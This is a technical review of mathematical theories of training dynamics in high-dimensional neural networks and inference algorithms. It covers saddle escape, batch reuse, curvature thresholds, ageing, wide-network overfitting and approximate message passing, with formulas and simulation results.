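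If λ is below 1, the force pushes M back towards zero, and M settles into fluctuations with variance 1/(1 − λ). At λ = 0.8 and d = 1,500, the overlap m then stays around 0.06 in size. If λ is above 1, the force pushes M away from zero. At λ = 1.2, M grows as exp(0.8t), so m reaches order 1 after roughly 4.6 units of time. Simulations at these values, run for ten units of time, showed both behaviours. Ben Arous and colleagues expect that one could prove escape in about d log d steps for every λ above 1 by joining such processes across the scales between 1/√d and 1. The theorem covers M only over a bounded time, so it establishes which way M moves but does not cover the whole escape.

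Rangriz (2025), in *Limit Theorems for Stochastic Gradient Descent in High-Dimensional Single-Layer Networks*, derives the corresponding process for single-index models with exponent 2 or more, where the step size is c/d and the weights can change length. The loss shrinks the weights while gradient noise lengthens them, and the two effects balance at some length r.

For exponents of 3 or more, the force on M at the balanced length always points back to zero. The loss shrinks the overlap at the same relative rate as the rest of the weights. Noise restores the rest because it acts in all d directions, but along the single hidden direction it produces only random motion. The overlap therefore stays near zero for any bounded time at this step size, consistent with the earlier argument that learning requires smaller steps and longer runs.

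At exponent 2 the force can point either way. For phase retrieval with label noise of variance s, Rangriz obtains

dM = −12 (r² − 1) M dt + noise

With a very small step size, r² is close to 1/3, so M grows as exp(8t). A larger step size raises r². The force points back to zero only if r exceeds 1, which requires s > 4 and

1/(12 + s) < c ≤ (√(5(8 + 3s)) − 2) / (4(12 + 5s))

Above the upper limit, no balanced length exists and the weights grow without bound. At s = 10, the window runs from 0.0455 to 0.0475. The noiseless label z² has a variance of only 2, so trapping needs label noise with more than twice that variance and a step size close to the largest stable one. In all other stable cases, the student drifts away from zero and can learn.

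### What a second pass over the data changes

The information exponent describes training on fresh examples. Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) show in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* that reusing the same examples can eliminate the delay. They fix n/d, where n is the batch size, and compare a student that uses the same batch at every step of gradient descent with one that receives a new batch each time.

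Suppose the teacher is y = z³ − 3z, where z is the input's component along the hidden direction, and the student's output starts at zero. In the first step, each example moves the weights along its input x by an amount proportional to y·g′(λ), where λ is the weighted sum inside the student. The resulting gain in overlap with the hidden direction is proportional to the average of y·z, which is 3 − 3 = 0, so the student learns nothing about that direction in the first step.

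The step has, however, changed the student's weighted sum on each training example by an amount proportional to that example's own label. This is the self-influence that the memory term in the DMFT equations describes. If the change is σy, the second step weights the example by y·g′(λ + σy) instead of y·g′(λ), and expanding this gives

y g′(λ) + σ y² g″(λ) + ½ σ² y³ g‴(λ) + …

The gain in overlap now also contains the averages of y²z and y³z. The first is zero by symmetry, but the second is 324, so after two steps the student's overlap doesn't vanish as d grows. With a fresh batch, the student's weighted sums don't depend on the labels, so the extra terms never appear.

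In simulations with d = 5,000 and batches of 15,000 examples, averaged over 32 runs, the student that reused its batch acquired an overlap in two steps and the student with fresh batches did not. Both followed the theoretical curves. Online SGD with one example per step would need on the order of d² examples for this teacher, or 25 million. Other researchers had reduced the number of examples needed for one-pass training to about d^(k/2) by smoothing the loss, and had conjectured that reusing examples could not do better. Dandi and colleagues disprove the conjecture, since a number of examples proportional to d is enough here.

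The theorem shows that gradient descent finds a hidden direction in two steps if some function F of the label has a non-zero average product with the input's component along that direction. The result assumes smoothness conditions on the activation, a suitable learning rate and a suitable penalty on large weights, and the proof uses polynomials F. If no function of the label has this property for any hidden direction, no fixed number of steps gives a non-vanishing overlap.

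Symmetry is the usual reason for this kind of failure. For the fourth Hermite polynomial, z⁴ − 6z² + 3, the label is the same for z and −z, so the average product of z with any function of the label is zero. In the same simulations neither student learned this teacher. Phase retrieval has the same symmetry. A teacher with two interchangeable hidden units, y = g(z₁) + g(z₂), has it only in the direction of z₁ − z₂, because swapping z₁ and z₂ changes the sign of the difference but not the label. If g is suitable, a few steps find the direction of the sum but not that of the difference. The same thing happens on the plateau of the online equations, before the student's units specialise.

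Ranking tasks by information exponent gives a different order from ranking them by symmetry. With fresh data, z³ − 3z is much harder to learn than phase retrieval. With reused data, z³ − 3z can be learned in two steps, whereas phase retrieval cannot be learned in any fixed number of steps.

### Predicting the escape from the curvature

*Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* extends the negative result to teachers that have both easy and hard directions, and uses the DMFT solution to predict when the student can escape. The solution determines the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, at the current point in training. If the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue whose eigenvector overlaps with a hard direction, gradient descent can escape.

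For a student with one hidden unit, the Hessian has the form

H = (1/n) Σᵢ Gᵢ xᵢ xᵢᵀ

where Gᵢ depends on the label and the student's prediction for example i. Imagine first that n is much larger than d. The curvature in a random direction is then the average of G, and the curvature along the hidden direction is the average of G·z². In phase retrieval, examples with a large z² have labels that the student underestimates, and for these examples G tends to be negative. The average of G·z² can therefore be negative even if the average of G is positive.

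With fewer examples, sampling noise spreads the eigenvalues over a range called the bulk, and the informative eigenvalue is visible only if it lies outside. With δ = n/d, it must be a solution x of

x = E[ δ G z² / (δ + G α(x)) ]

that is below both zero and the lower edge of the bulk. Here α(x) is the average of 1/(eigenvalue − x) over the bulk, which one can compute from the distribution of G. As δ grows, the right-hand side approaches the average of G·z², as in the simple argument. DMFT supplies the joint distribution of G and z after each number of steps, so a computer can find the smallest δ at which a solution exists.

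The weights depend on the same inputs that appear in H, and the proof handles this with the conditioning argument used for AMP. The training path determines only a part of the data matrix whose rank does not grow with d, so this part can add a few isolated eigenvalues but leaves the bulk of the spectrum unchanged. The hard directions are uncorrelated with anything that training has produced, so the equation for their eigenvalues separates from the rest.

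For noiseless phase retrieval with one hidden GeLU unit (a smooth relative of the ReLU), the threshold in n/d is 4.35 at the random start and 5.85 after ten steps, and it approaches the value of about 6.0 mentioned earlier in the limit of many steps. For an activation that is nearly quadratic around zero, the threshold rises from 2.0 to about 3.6, and the simulated success rate again jumped from near zero to near one around the long-time value. In these experiments, a run counted as a success if it reached an overlap of at least 0.5 within 1,000 steps.

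These thresholds are far higher than necessary. In phase retrieval, a spectral method achieves weak recovery, an overlap that stays above zero as d grows, for any n/d above 0.5, and researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can do so below 0.5. The GeLU unit needs twelve times as much data. Starting gradient descent from the optimal spectral estimate reduced the requirement about fivefold, but it remained above 0.5.

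The form of H explains the gap. Gradient descent near the fixed point behaves like a spectral method, since it amplifies the eigenvectors of H with negative eigenvalues. The best spectral method chooses each example's weight to find the hidden direction, but in gradient descent the activation, the loss and the earlier steps determine the weights G, which are not tuned for this. The paper gives a simple case in which the activation is quadratic near zero and the model's initial weights are extremely small. Training then amounts to repeated multiplication by a matrix that weights example i by the derivative of its loss at a prediction of zero, and this weighting is generally not the best.

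### Delayed generalisation

The same picture explains a form of grokking, in which a model fits its training data long before it performs well on new data. At first the student cannot learn the hard direction, but it still reduces the training loss by fitting accidental patterns, so a gap opens between training and test error. If n/d is above the threshold, the negative curvature then moves the weights towards the hidden direction and the gap closes. Just above the threshold the curvature is weak, so this should take a long time.

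Runs of a GeLU unit on phase retrieval with d = 5,000 behaved in this way:

| n/d | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 | The overlap stayed near zero |
| 10 | The student learned the direction after about 300 steps |
| 15 | After about 100 steps |
| 17.5 | After about 80 steps |
| 50 | Quickly, with almost no gap between training and test error |

At 17.5, the training loss fell early while the test loss stayed near its initial value. Both later levelled off at about 0.6, which closed the gap between them. They did not reach zero because a single GeLU unit cannot represent z².

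The paper proves its results about hard directions and curvature, but the link from curvature to learning is still a hypothesis. The curvature theorem for many steps assumes the DMFT solution converges. The curvature results cover a single hidden unit, or a very wide layer with a small correction, but not a network with a few units.

The simulations support the hypothesis but cannot cleanly separate the two stages, because log d is only 8.5 at d = 5,000. The threshold is also lower in the first few steps than later, so at moderate d a student may begin to escape before its curvature reaches the long-time value. It could then learn the direction with somewhat less data than the limit predicts.

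## What does the theory miss late in training?

The solution of the DMFT equations, which describe the limit of infinite d, may settle, slow down or change course as t grows. Separately, a network of finite size may eventually do something that the solution never does. For example, the network may escape from near zero overlap after a time of order log d, while the solution stays at zero overlap forever.

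### Training that comes to rest

In the simplest case, the solution of the DMFT equations converges. Celentano and colleagues call the convergence exponential if the typical weight, the typical prediction and the random forces approach final values exponentially fast, and the effect of a small perturbation also decays exponentially. The memory integrals then become constants, leaving a few equations that don't involve time.

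Linear regression with more examples than features shows how this works. Let g be the distance that a weight eventually moves under a constant push of size 1, which is the integral of the response function G_θ. Let κ be the total strength with which the training set pulls a displaced weight back, which is Γ plus the integral of G_ℓ. The weight stops where pull and push balance, and the equations for the predictions give a second relation:

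g = 1/κ and κ = 1/(1 + g/δ)

Together they give κ = 1 − 1/δ, where δ = n/d. At the end of training, the student's error on a training example is κ times what it would be if the example were new. With n = 2d, κ is 1/2, so the mean squared training error is a quarter of the test error E. The final weights differ from the teacher's by random amounts of variance E/δ, so E = σ² + E/δ, where σ² is the variance of the label noise. For σ² = 0.1 this gives E = 0.2 and a training error of 0.05, matching the earlier table for gradient flow.

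For convex losses, Celentano and colleagues show that these equations match the ones statisticians had derived for the minimiser of the training loss without analysing training. They prove exponential convergence when the loss on each example is strongly convex and n > d, and when it is convex and training includes a penalty on the squared weights. In both cases, gradient flow at finite d also approaches the minimiser exponentially, at a rate that does not shrink as d grows, so the limits in d and t can be taken in either order.

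The equations also determine the speed of convergence. Classical theory bounds it by the smallest curvature of the loss anywhere, which is usually too crude for comparing two loss functions. Celentano and colleagues sketch a sharper calculation that fixes each example's curvature at its final value. The rate is then the lower edge of the final Hessian's range of eigenvalues, which can be computed numerically from a small set of equations. They do not prove this step, and they leave open when exponential convergence holds for non-convex losses.

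### Langevin dynamics that forget their start

Langevin dynamics, which add noise to gradient flow, never come to rest. They are usually used to draw samples. With noise of the right strength, the weights eventually have a probability density proportional to exp(−H), where H is the total loss.

A single weight with the loss aθ²/2 shows what settling means here. It follows dθ = −aθ dt + √2 dB, where B is a Brownian motion. If it starts at zero, its correlation function for s ≤ t is

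C(t,s) = [exp(−a(t−s)) − exp(−a(t+s))]/a

The second exponential comes from the initial condition and vanishes as s grows. The remaining correlation, exp(−aτ)/a, depends only on the time difference τ = t − s, a property called time-translation invariance. A push of size 1 at time s shifts the weight at time t by exp(−aτ), which is minus the derivative of this correlation with respect to τ. This link between response and correlation is the fluctuation-dissipation relation.

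Fan, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical mean-field analysis of adaptive Langevin diffusions*, study these properties in Bayesian linear regression, where the samples come from the posterior, the distribution of the coefficients given the data and a prior belief about them. They prove that if the DMFT solution approximately has both properties, its long-time limit solves the static equations that physicists had derived by the replica method, a heuristic for averaging over random data. They also prove that the solution has both properties, up to errors that shrink exponentially with time, whenever the posterior satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality, a condition under which the influence of the starting point on Langevin dynamics decays exponentially. The inequality holds if the prior's logarithm is strongly concave, if there is enough label noise, or if there are enough examples per feature.

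When the prior is correct, the static equations imply that estimating all d coefficients from n examples gives the same mean squared error as estimating each one from its own noisy measurement, with noise variance (σ² + e)/δ, where e is the mean squared error of the posterior average. For a Gaussian prior of variance 1, σ² = 0.1 and n = 2d, e is 0.084, compared with 0.1 for least squares. A single Langevin sample has twice the error, 0.169, because it also fluctuates around the posterior average.

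Fan and colleagues also let the algorithm learn the prior's parameters while it samples. If a log-Sobolev inequality holds uniformly along the way, the parameters converge within a time that does not grow with d, though not necessarily to their true values. An earlier analysis of a related algorithm needed a time proportional to n and d. For a prior made of two Gaussians, the function the algorithm descends had a second minimum besides the true parameters, and the starting values determined where the algorithm ended.

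### Ageing

Some systems never lose their dependence on their starting state in this way, and a two-time plot reveals this. It shows the correlation C(t_w + τ, t_w) between the state at a waiting time t_w and the state a further time τ later, plotted against τ, with one curve for each of several waiting times. If the dynamics have settled into time-translation invariance, the curves for large t_w coincide. In an ageing system, the curves fall more slowly as t_w increases, so their rate of decay indicates how long the system has been running.

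Gradient flow on a random quadratic energy ages, and it can be solved by hand. Let W be the symmetric noise matrix from the discussion of AMP, and let x be a vector of length √d that moves to reduce −½ x·Wx while keeping its length. The state at time t is proportional to exp(Wt)x(0), which makes the flow a continuous version of the power method. Averaging over the eigenvalues of W, which lie between −2 and 2 as d goes to infinity, gives for long times

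C(t,s) = (2√(ts)/(t + s))^(3/2)

The correlation depends only on the ratio of the two times.

| Further time τ | t_w = 10 | t_w = 100 | t_w = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.41 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.92 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.41 |

After a waiting time of 10, the correlation falls to 0.41 over the next 100 units of time. After a waiting time of 1,000, the state barely changes over the next 100 units. The system slows down but never stops, since the correlation eventually goes to zero for every waiting time.

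In the infinite-d limit, the energy per coordinate is about −1 + 3/(8t), which approaches the minimum of −1, yet the state's overlap with the leading eigenvector, the true minimiser, is zero at every t. At finite d, the largest eigenvalues are about d^(−2/3) apart. Once t is much longer than d^(2/3), which is 100 at d = 1,000, the leading eigenvector dominates, the state stops moving, and ageing ends.

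With cubic or higher-order energies, even the energy fails to reach its minimum. *Analytical Solution of the Off-Equilibrium Dynamics of a Long Range Spin-Glass Model* (Cugliandolo and Kurchan, 1993) solves the long-time DMFT equations for the spherical p-spin glass, whose energy is a random polynomial of degree p on a sphere. In the ageing regime, the solution depends on the two times only through a single variable, and the energy stays at a threshold above its minimum. Stationary points below the threshold are typically minima, and those above it are saddles with very many downhill directions. Only a few nearly flat directions remain at the threshold, so the system slows as it descends toward it.

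This solution rests on an assumed form for the late dynamics. *On Mean Field Glassy Dynamics out of Equilibrium* (1994) proposes a family of ageing solutions for a related model but does not manage to show that the dynamics converge to any of them. Ben Arous, Dembo and Guionnet (2004), in *Cugliandolo-Kurchan equations for dynamics of Spin-Glasses*, treat the spherical models mathematically and list the failure of the fluctuation-dissipation relation among the typical long-time phenomena. Fan and colleagues' derivation of the static equations does not work without that relation. They describe rigorous long-time analyses of DMFT as rare except in models with rotational symmetry, such as the quadratic one above.

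### A signal that slow dynamics fail to find

Ageing matters for learning when the data contain a hidden signal. In *Marvels and pitfalls of the Langevin algorithm in noisy high-dimensional inference*, Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues (2020) give the student two noisy observations of the same hidden vector. One is a matrix of products of two coordinates, with noise variance Δ₂, and the other is a three-way table of products of three coordinates, with noise variance Δ₃. The student runs Langevin dynamics on the posterior, starting from a tiny overlap with the hidden vector.

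AMP finds the vector whenever Δ₂ is below 1, regardless of Δ₃. Langevin dynamics do worse. At Δ₂ = 0.7, AMP needed a few dozen iterations. For Langevin dynamics, reducing Δ₃, the noise in the table, improved the final accuracy but greatly lengthened the time taken to reach it, and below a certain Δ₃ that time appeared to diverge.

Sarao Mannelli and colleagues explain this by supposing that the student first behaves as though there were no signal and settles near the threshold states. Let q be the normalised overlap between two typical configurations in the same threshold state, so that a larger q means a narrower trap. It satisfies

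1/(1 − q)² = 2q/Δ₃ + 1/Δ₂

Each round of an AMP-like recursion then multiplies a small overlap with the hidden vector by (1 − q)/Δ₂, so the overlap grows only if 1 − q exceeds Δ₂. At Δ₂ = 0.7, the factor is 1.11 for Δ₃ = 2 and 0.80 for Δ₃ = 0.5. Lowering Δ₃, the noise in the table, gives the table more weight in the loss. This makes the landscape rougher and the traps narrower, and the signal in the matrix is no longer enough to move the student out.

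The factor equals 1 at Δ₂ = √(Δ₃/2), which is 0.71 for Δ₃ = 1. Solving the DMFT equations numerically and extrapolating the growing escape times gave 0.72. The two values agree well, but neither has been proved. The numerical value comes from fitting a power law to an escape time that seems to diverge, and the formula assumes that the student has fully reached the threshold, which it approaches only slowly.

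The student can avoid the trap by first learning from the matrix alone and then gradually adding the table. This works here because the loss splits into an easy part and a hard part. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues do not expect such a split in general.

### Wide networks learn first and overfit later

The DMFT solution can seem to settle and then change course. *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (Montanari and Urbani, 2025) reports this for two-layer networks with input dimension d, m hidden units and the output scaled by 1/m, as in the infinite-width theory. Unit i has a second-layer weight aᵢ and a first-layer weight vector whose length is fixed at 1. Gradient flow trains both layers on n = αmd examples, with α fixed, so a wider network also receives more data. At d = 200, m = 100 and α = 0.3, there are 6,000 examples and 20,100 weights.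 The labels come from a single-index teacher plus noise, and time is scaled so that a hidden unit can move by order 1 in one unit of time.

Montanari and Urbani simplify the equations in two ways. The network's error on each example is a random function of the weights, and they replace it with a Gaussian random function that has the same mean and covariance. They also start all the aᵢ at the same value, which makes the hidden units statistically identical and keeps the number of unknown functions fixed as m grows. Because m goes to infinity only after n and d, a time of order m stays bounded as n and d grow. For large m, they guess how each quantity scales with m on each time scale, then check that the guesses fit the equations and each other.

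The size of the second-layer weights controls overfitting. According to a theorem by Peter Bartlett, the ability of such a network to fit random labels is at most of order ā√(d/n), where ā is the average size of the aᵢ. Since n = αmd, this bound is ā/√(αm). A wide network can therefore fit the noise in its labels only if ā grows to order √m.

Suppose first that the aᵢ start at order 1, the mean-field initialisation. At times of order 1, the DMFT equations reduce to two, for the common second-layer weight a and the overlap v of each unit with the hidden direction:

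dv/dt = αa(1 − v²)(φ′(v) − a h′(v²) v)

da/dt = α(φ(v) − a h(v²))

h(q) is the average product of the outputs of two units whose weight vectors have overlap q, and φ(v) is the same average for a unit and the teacher. If the teacher uses the same function as the units, h and φ are equal. In one of the paper's examples, h(q) = 0.9q + q³/6 and the label noise has variance 0.09. The term 0.9q makes the overlap grow immediately from v = 0. The solution goes to a = v = 1, where the network equals the teacher. Half the mean squared test error falls from 0.58 to 0.045, the contribution of the label noise, and the training error stays close to the test error throughout.

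The solution of these two equations stays at a = v = 1 forever, but a network of finite width eventually moves away from it. The next correction to a grows like t/m, so it is negligible at times of order 1 and large when t is comparable to m. The second-layer weights then grow to order √m, and the training error goes to zero as the network fits the noise. At the same time, v falls to order 1/√m. Montanari and Urbani call this feature unlearning, because the network loses the hidden direction it had learned. In the example, their formulas give a final test error between 0.13 and 0.15, about three times its earlier value.

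If the aᵢ start at order √m, as a lazy initialisation requires, the network never has a good phase:

| Time | aᵢ start at order 1 | aᵢ start at order √m |
|---|---|---|
| Order 1/m | Little happens | Learns the best linear approximation to the teacher |
| Order 1 | Learns the hidden direction; training and test error fall together | First-layer weights move at right angles to the hidden direction; training error falls, test error does not |
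| Order m and beyond | Fits the label noise and unlearns the direction | Fits any remaining noise; test error rises further |

With a = γ₀√m at the start, the test error in the example levels off at 0.128 + 0.083γ₀². The network can already fit noise, so it memorises the training data. If γ₀ is above a threshold, the training error reaches zero at times of order 1. Otherwise it plateaus at a positive value and reaches zero only at times of order m, as the second-layer weights slowly grow to the threshold.

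Training on pure-noise labels isolates this slow growth. With aᵢ of order 1, the network first learns to output roughly zero. At times of order √m, its weights move substantially, but the training error hardly changes. The error falls only at times of order m. Throughout this last stage, a changes slowly and everything else adjusts to it quickly, so the training error is close to the value it would reach if a stayed fixed at its current size. Montanari and Urbani found this numerically and leave open whether it is exact.

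Simulations of SGD on ordinary two-layer networks, without the Gaussian substitution, followed the DMFT curves well, including at d = 200. Two theorems about the original network support part of the theory. One shows that the gap between test and training error is at most a constant times (1 + t)²/√m, so a network that starts with aᵢ of order 1 cannot overfit before a time of order m^(1/4). The other confirms the two equations for v and a up to a time of order (log m)^(1/3). At m = 10,000, m^(1/4) is only 10, so the theorems cover only times much shorter than the predicted time scale, which is of order m. When the teacher has two or more hidden directions, some learning can also be delayed until a time of order log d, which the calculation does not include.

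The result implies that the best time to stop training is at the end of the learning phase, and that the safe window after it grows with the network's width m. If the data grow in proportion to m, the window lasts for a time of order 100 at m = 100 and of order 10,000 at m = 10,000. Training until the error on noisy labels reaches zero generally gives worse test error. A theory that covers only the learning phase, such as the neuron-distribution theory for infinite width, correctly predicts the best test error but misses the later increase.

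### Diagonal linear networks

The width is not the only parameter that can stretch the clock. Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026), in *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks*, apply DMFT to the diagonal linear networks mentioned earlier, here with the coefficient w = (u² − v²)/2 for each feature. Every u and v starts at the same value u₀, and a penalty of strength λ shrinks them. With unlimited data, each coefficient follows

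dw/dt = −√(w² + u₀⁴ exp(−2λt)) (w − w*) − λw

where w* is the teacher's coefficient.

When u₀ is large, the square root is close to u₀² at first, so the model behaves like ordinary linear regression and w approaches w* at the rate u₀². The penalty shrinks the u₀⁴ term, which stops dominating at about t = 2 log(u₀)/λ. With u₀ = 10 and λ = 0.1, the first phase is over by t = 0.05 and the second begins at about t = 46. After that, each coefficient larger than λ settles at w* − λ, and those smaller than λ go to zero. When data are limited and the teacher uses few features, the early solution fits the training examples but generalises poorly, while the late, sparse solution generalises well, which is another form of delayed generalisation. DMFT captures this delay because it depends on u₀ and λ but not on d, whereas it misses an escape that happens at a time of order log d.

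With a small initialization and no penalty, w stays near zero at first and grows roughly as ½u₀² exp(w*t). With u₀ = 0.01, a coefficient of 1 becomes visible at t ≈ 10 and a coefficient of 0.5 at t ≈ 20. The loss therefore plateaus, then falls as the model learns the coefficients one after another, on a time scale of log(1/u₀).

With fewer examples than features and no penalty, the initialisation also determines which solution training reaches. All runs fit the data, but a smaller u₀ leads to a solution closer to the one with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, which suits sparse teachers. A smaller u₀ also makes the loss fall more slowly, as exp(−2γt) with a smaller γ, so better generalisation takes longer training. Nishiyama and Imaizumi obtained the time scales with the same guess-and-check method as Montanari and Urbani, and simulations at d = 200 showed the predicted scaling.

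### Escape over a barrier

Limits taken over bounded times miss activated escape, in which noise carries a system over a barrier and out of a trap. In Langevin dynamics, the total loss H is typically a sum over d coordinates or n examples, so the barrier between two traps can grow in proportion to d. If the barrier has height b·d, the system is less likely to be at the top than at the bottom by a factor of exp(−bd), and crossing takes a time of roughly exp(bd).

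With b = 0.05, the wait is about 150 units of time at d = 100, 22,000 at d = 200 and 5 × 10²¹ at d = 1,000. For any fixed T, the probability of crossing before T goes to zero as d grows, so the DMFT solution stays in the trap, even if t is then taken to infinity. At finite d, however, the dynamics eventually sample the whole posterior. In the matrix-and-table problem, a finite student therefore eventually finds the hidden vector, even where the DMFT solution appears never to do so.

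For large systems the difference has little practical effect. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues point out that the algorithm can take a time exponential in the system size to reach the final distribution, which makes it useless for that purpose. The difference matters in small simulations, because a run at d = 100 may leave a trap that a run at d = 1,000 would never leave.

The estimate exp(bd) also assumes noise of constant strength. Gradient flow has no noise, so it cannot climb. The noise of SGD disappears once the model fits every training example exactly, as in the earlier linear regression with n < d, so a student that has memorised its data can stay where it is permanently, whatever d is.

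## Which results follow training for longer, and what do they need?

To cover training beyond a fixed time, a proof has to control how small deviations from the prediction build up. Suppose each step multiplies the existing deviation by a factor r and adds a new one of 0.001. After 100 steps the total is 0.01 if r = 0.9, 0.1 if r = 1 and 138 if r = 1.1. Bounds based on Grönwall's inequality use the worst possible r at every step. Proofs that cover longer times show either that new deviations cancel instead of adding up, or that r stays at or below about 1 for most of the run.

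### Fresh examples at every step

In online SGD, each new example is independent of the current weights no matter how long training has run, so a proof doesn't have to condition on the earlier steps as the AMP proofs do.

With one hidden direction, the average change in the overlap m depends only on m. The rest of each change is random, with mean zero whatever happened before. The running sum of these random parts is a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its current value. The variances of its steps add up, and by Doob's inequality, the probability that the sum ever exceeds c times its final standard deviation is at most 1/c².

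In the earlier example with information exponent 3 (d = 10,000, a learning rate of 0.01 and 100 million examples), each example changes the overlap by a random amount of about 10⁻⁶. Because these changes form a martingale, they add up to about 0.01, which is no larger than the starting overlap. If they all had the same sign, they would add up to about 100.

The recovery theorem of Ben Arous and colleagues covers runs of any polynomial length in d. The learning rate must lie well above 1/α and well below 1/√α, where α is the number of examples divided by d. When α is a million, these limits are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³. The theorem also assumes that the gradient noise along the hidden direction has bounded variance, and that gradient flow on the average loss reaches the solution from any positive overlap. It doesn't require the loss to be convex or to have bounded second derivatives.

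The theorem establishes whether the run succeeds and roughly how many examples it needs, but it doesn't predict the overlap throughout the search. Training on fresh examples also requires enough data to last the whole run. One could split a fixed data set into batches and use each batch once, but splitting 20,000 examples across 50 steps would leave only 400 examples per batch for 10,000 features.

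### Many more examples than features

As described earlier, Han compares full-batch gradient descent at large n/d with gradient descent on the average loss for Gaussian inputs. If w̄ is the weight vector on this second path and u the teacher's, Stein's lemma gives

w̄ₜ₊₁ = (1 − η aₜ) w̄ₜ + η bₜ u

The numbers aₜ and bₜ depend only on the squared length q of w̄ₜ and its overlap m with u. Phase retrieval shows how the recursion works. If u has length 1, then a = 2(3q − 1) and b = 4m. The overlap and the length p of the part of w̄ orthogonal to u follow

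mₜ₊₁ = [1 − 6η(q − 1)] mₜ

pₜ₊₁ = [1 − 6η(q − 1/3)] pₜ

where q = m² + p². While m is small, p² settles at 1/3, and m then grows by a factor of 1 + 4η per step. At η = 0.1 and d = 10,000, an overlap of 0.01 reaches order 1 after about 14 steps. The recursion can describe this escape because it starts from the run's actual weights.

Up to logarithmic factors, the distance between the run and the path after t steps is at most

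B(t) / √min(d, n/d)

where B(t) is a sum over the earlier steps s. The term for step s is the product, over all later steps, of 1 + ηc + ε. Here c is the size of the most negative eigenvalue of the average Hessian at w̄, or zero if there is none, and ε is a tiny allowance that shrinks with d. Each term therefore describes how much the later steps could amplify an error made at step s.

If the path enters a region where every step brings it closer to the solution, B stops growing. Han's bound then holds for up to n¹⁰⁰ steps, provided that the path reaches this region within a power of log d steps and the steps before then don't amplify errors too much. The theorem also requires smooth functions, a small enough step size, and independent subgaussian features.

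When the slope of the student's function is never zero, as with the sigmoid, training has almost no search phase. The weights approach the teacher's at a geometric rate until the distance between them is about 1/√min(d, n/d), up to logarithmic factors.

Phase retrieval is harder because its search takes about log d steps. During the search, the average loss has curvature −4 along the hidden direction, so the overlap and the bound on the errors both grow by a factor of 1 + 4η per step. The overlap must grow from about 1/√d to 1, so B is about √d by the end. The bound then stays small only if n/d is well above d, which means n must be well above d². Earlier work had shown that with Gaussian features, order d examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors.

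Han's simulations suggest that this gap is partly real. With 3,000 examples, ±1 features gave the same average overlap curve as Gaussian features at d = 50, but not at d = 100 or 150. The theorem guarantees agreement only up to about √3,000 ≈ 55 features. It also requires the features to have zero third moment, and skewed features departed from the Gaussian curve even at d = 50.

The proof compares each run with one trained without a particular example. The difference is small enough that the weights are nearly independent of any single example, a property that online SGD has automatically. At n = 2d, the weights no longer concentrate around any deterministic vector, and this approach fails.

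Since the recursion needs only two numbers, it can also be solved without any data, given the student's function and the length of the teacher's weight vector. Han compared this calculation with gradient descent on 10,000 examples with 300 features. The calculation closely matched the actual overlap for three functions, including x² + 2x, which the convergence theorem doesn't cover.

### Smaller errors in message passing

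When n is proportional to d, the longest-running guarantees are for AMP. Rush and Venkataramanan's proof covers a number of steps of order log d / log log d, which is about five at d = 10⁶. After five steps, an error that halves at each step would still be 3% of its initial size. *A Non-Asymptotic Framework for Approximate Message Passing in Spiked Models* (Li and Wei, 2023) goes beyond this limit.

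Li and Wei study the problem of finding a vector v in a noisy matrix. They write each iterate as

vₖ₊₁ = αₖ₊₁ v + (β₁φ₁ + … + βₖφₖ) + ξₖ

The φ are independent Gaussian vectors, and the residual ξₖ lies in a k-dimensional subspace. The coefficients β depend on the noise in a complicated way, but there are only k of them, while each φ has d coordinates. Averages over the coordinates are therefore accurate for all possible values of the coefficients at once, so the proof doesn't depend on how the coefficients arose. The residual often stays of relative size √(k/d), up to logarithmic factors. Without those factors, it would be about 0.1 after 100 steps at d = 10,000.

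When v is a vector of +1s and −1s and AMP starts from the leading eigenvector, their analysis covers a number of steps up to d divided by a power of log d. This holds even in the difficult case where the signal strength λ approaches the threshold of 1. The analysis also confirms a 2021 conjecture that AMP needs no separate final refinement stage.

### Phase retrieval from a random start

Chen, Shen and Xu (2026), in *Approximate Message Passing with Random Initialization for Phase Retrieval*, start AMP from random weights rather than from the leading eigenvector, which already overlaps with the signal. Each noiseless label gives the size of the teacher's weighted sum but not its sign, and the algorithm uses a tanh function to compute the best guess of that sign from its current estimate.

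After t steps, the estimate is close to sₜθ* plus noise of variance 1, where θ* is the teacher's weight vector. The estimate's normalised overlap with θ* is sₜ/√(1 + sₜ²). Let δ = n/d.

**Breaking the symmetry.** At first the signal strength obeys

sₜ₊₁ ≈ √(2δ) sₜ + κₜ

where κₜ is a random kick, approximately Gaussian with variance 5/d. The kick arises because an average over n examples differs slightly from its expected value. State evolution leaves it out, since it vanishes as d grows. But the starting value s₀ also vanishes, with a variance of only 1/d, so a typical kick is more than twice as large as a typical start.

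Repeating the recursion gives

sₜ ≈ (2δ)^(t/2) · [s₀ + κ₀/(2δ)^(1/2) + κ₁/(2δ) + …]

and the variance of the bracket approaches (1/d)(1 + 5/(2δ − 1)). At δ = 1 this is 6/d, so the start contributes only a sixth of it. The final sign of s then differs from the sign of s₀ in about 37% of runs. At δ = 0.6 the variance is 26/d, and the start contributes 4%. A recursion that used the correct s₀ but no kicks would therefore often predict the wrong sign and the wrong escape time.

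The kicks also help the algorithm by quickly giving some overlap to a run that starts with almost none. Chen and colleagues show that the sum is unlikely to be very close to zero, so the algorithm escapes in order log d steps when √(2δ) is above 1, that is, when δ is above 0.5.

For δ = 1, the linear growth brings s to order 1 in about 11 steps at d = 10⁴, 17 at 10⁶ and 24 at 10⁸. These times are well beyond the limit of order log d / log log d. The analysis can cover them because the non-Gaussian errors barely grow in this phase. In the leading approximation, each step multiplies the signal by √(2δ) and leaves the errors the same size.

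Once the signal s reaches about d^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors, the kicks no longer matter and s grows exponentially. At d = 10⁸ this level is 0.01, while a typical kick is 0.0002. The signal grows by a factor of at least (1 + √(2δ))/2 per step, or 1.21 at δ = 1, until it reaches a fixed positive value. Weak recovery therefore takes order log d steps in total.

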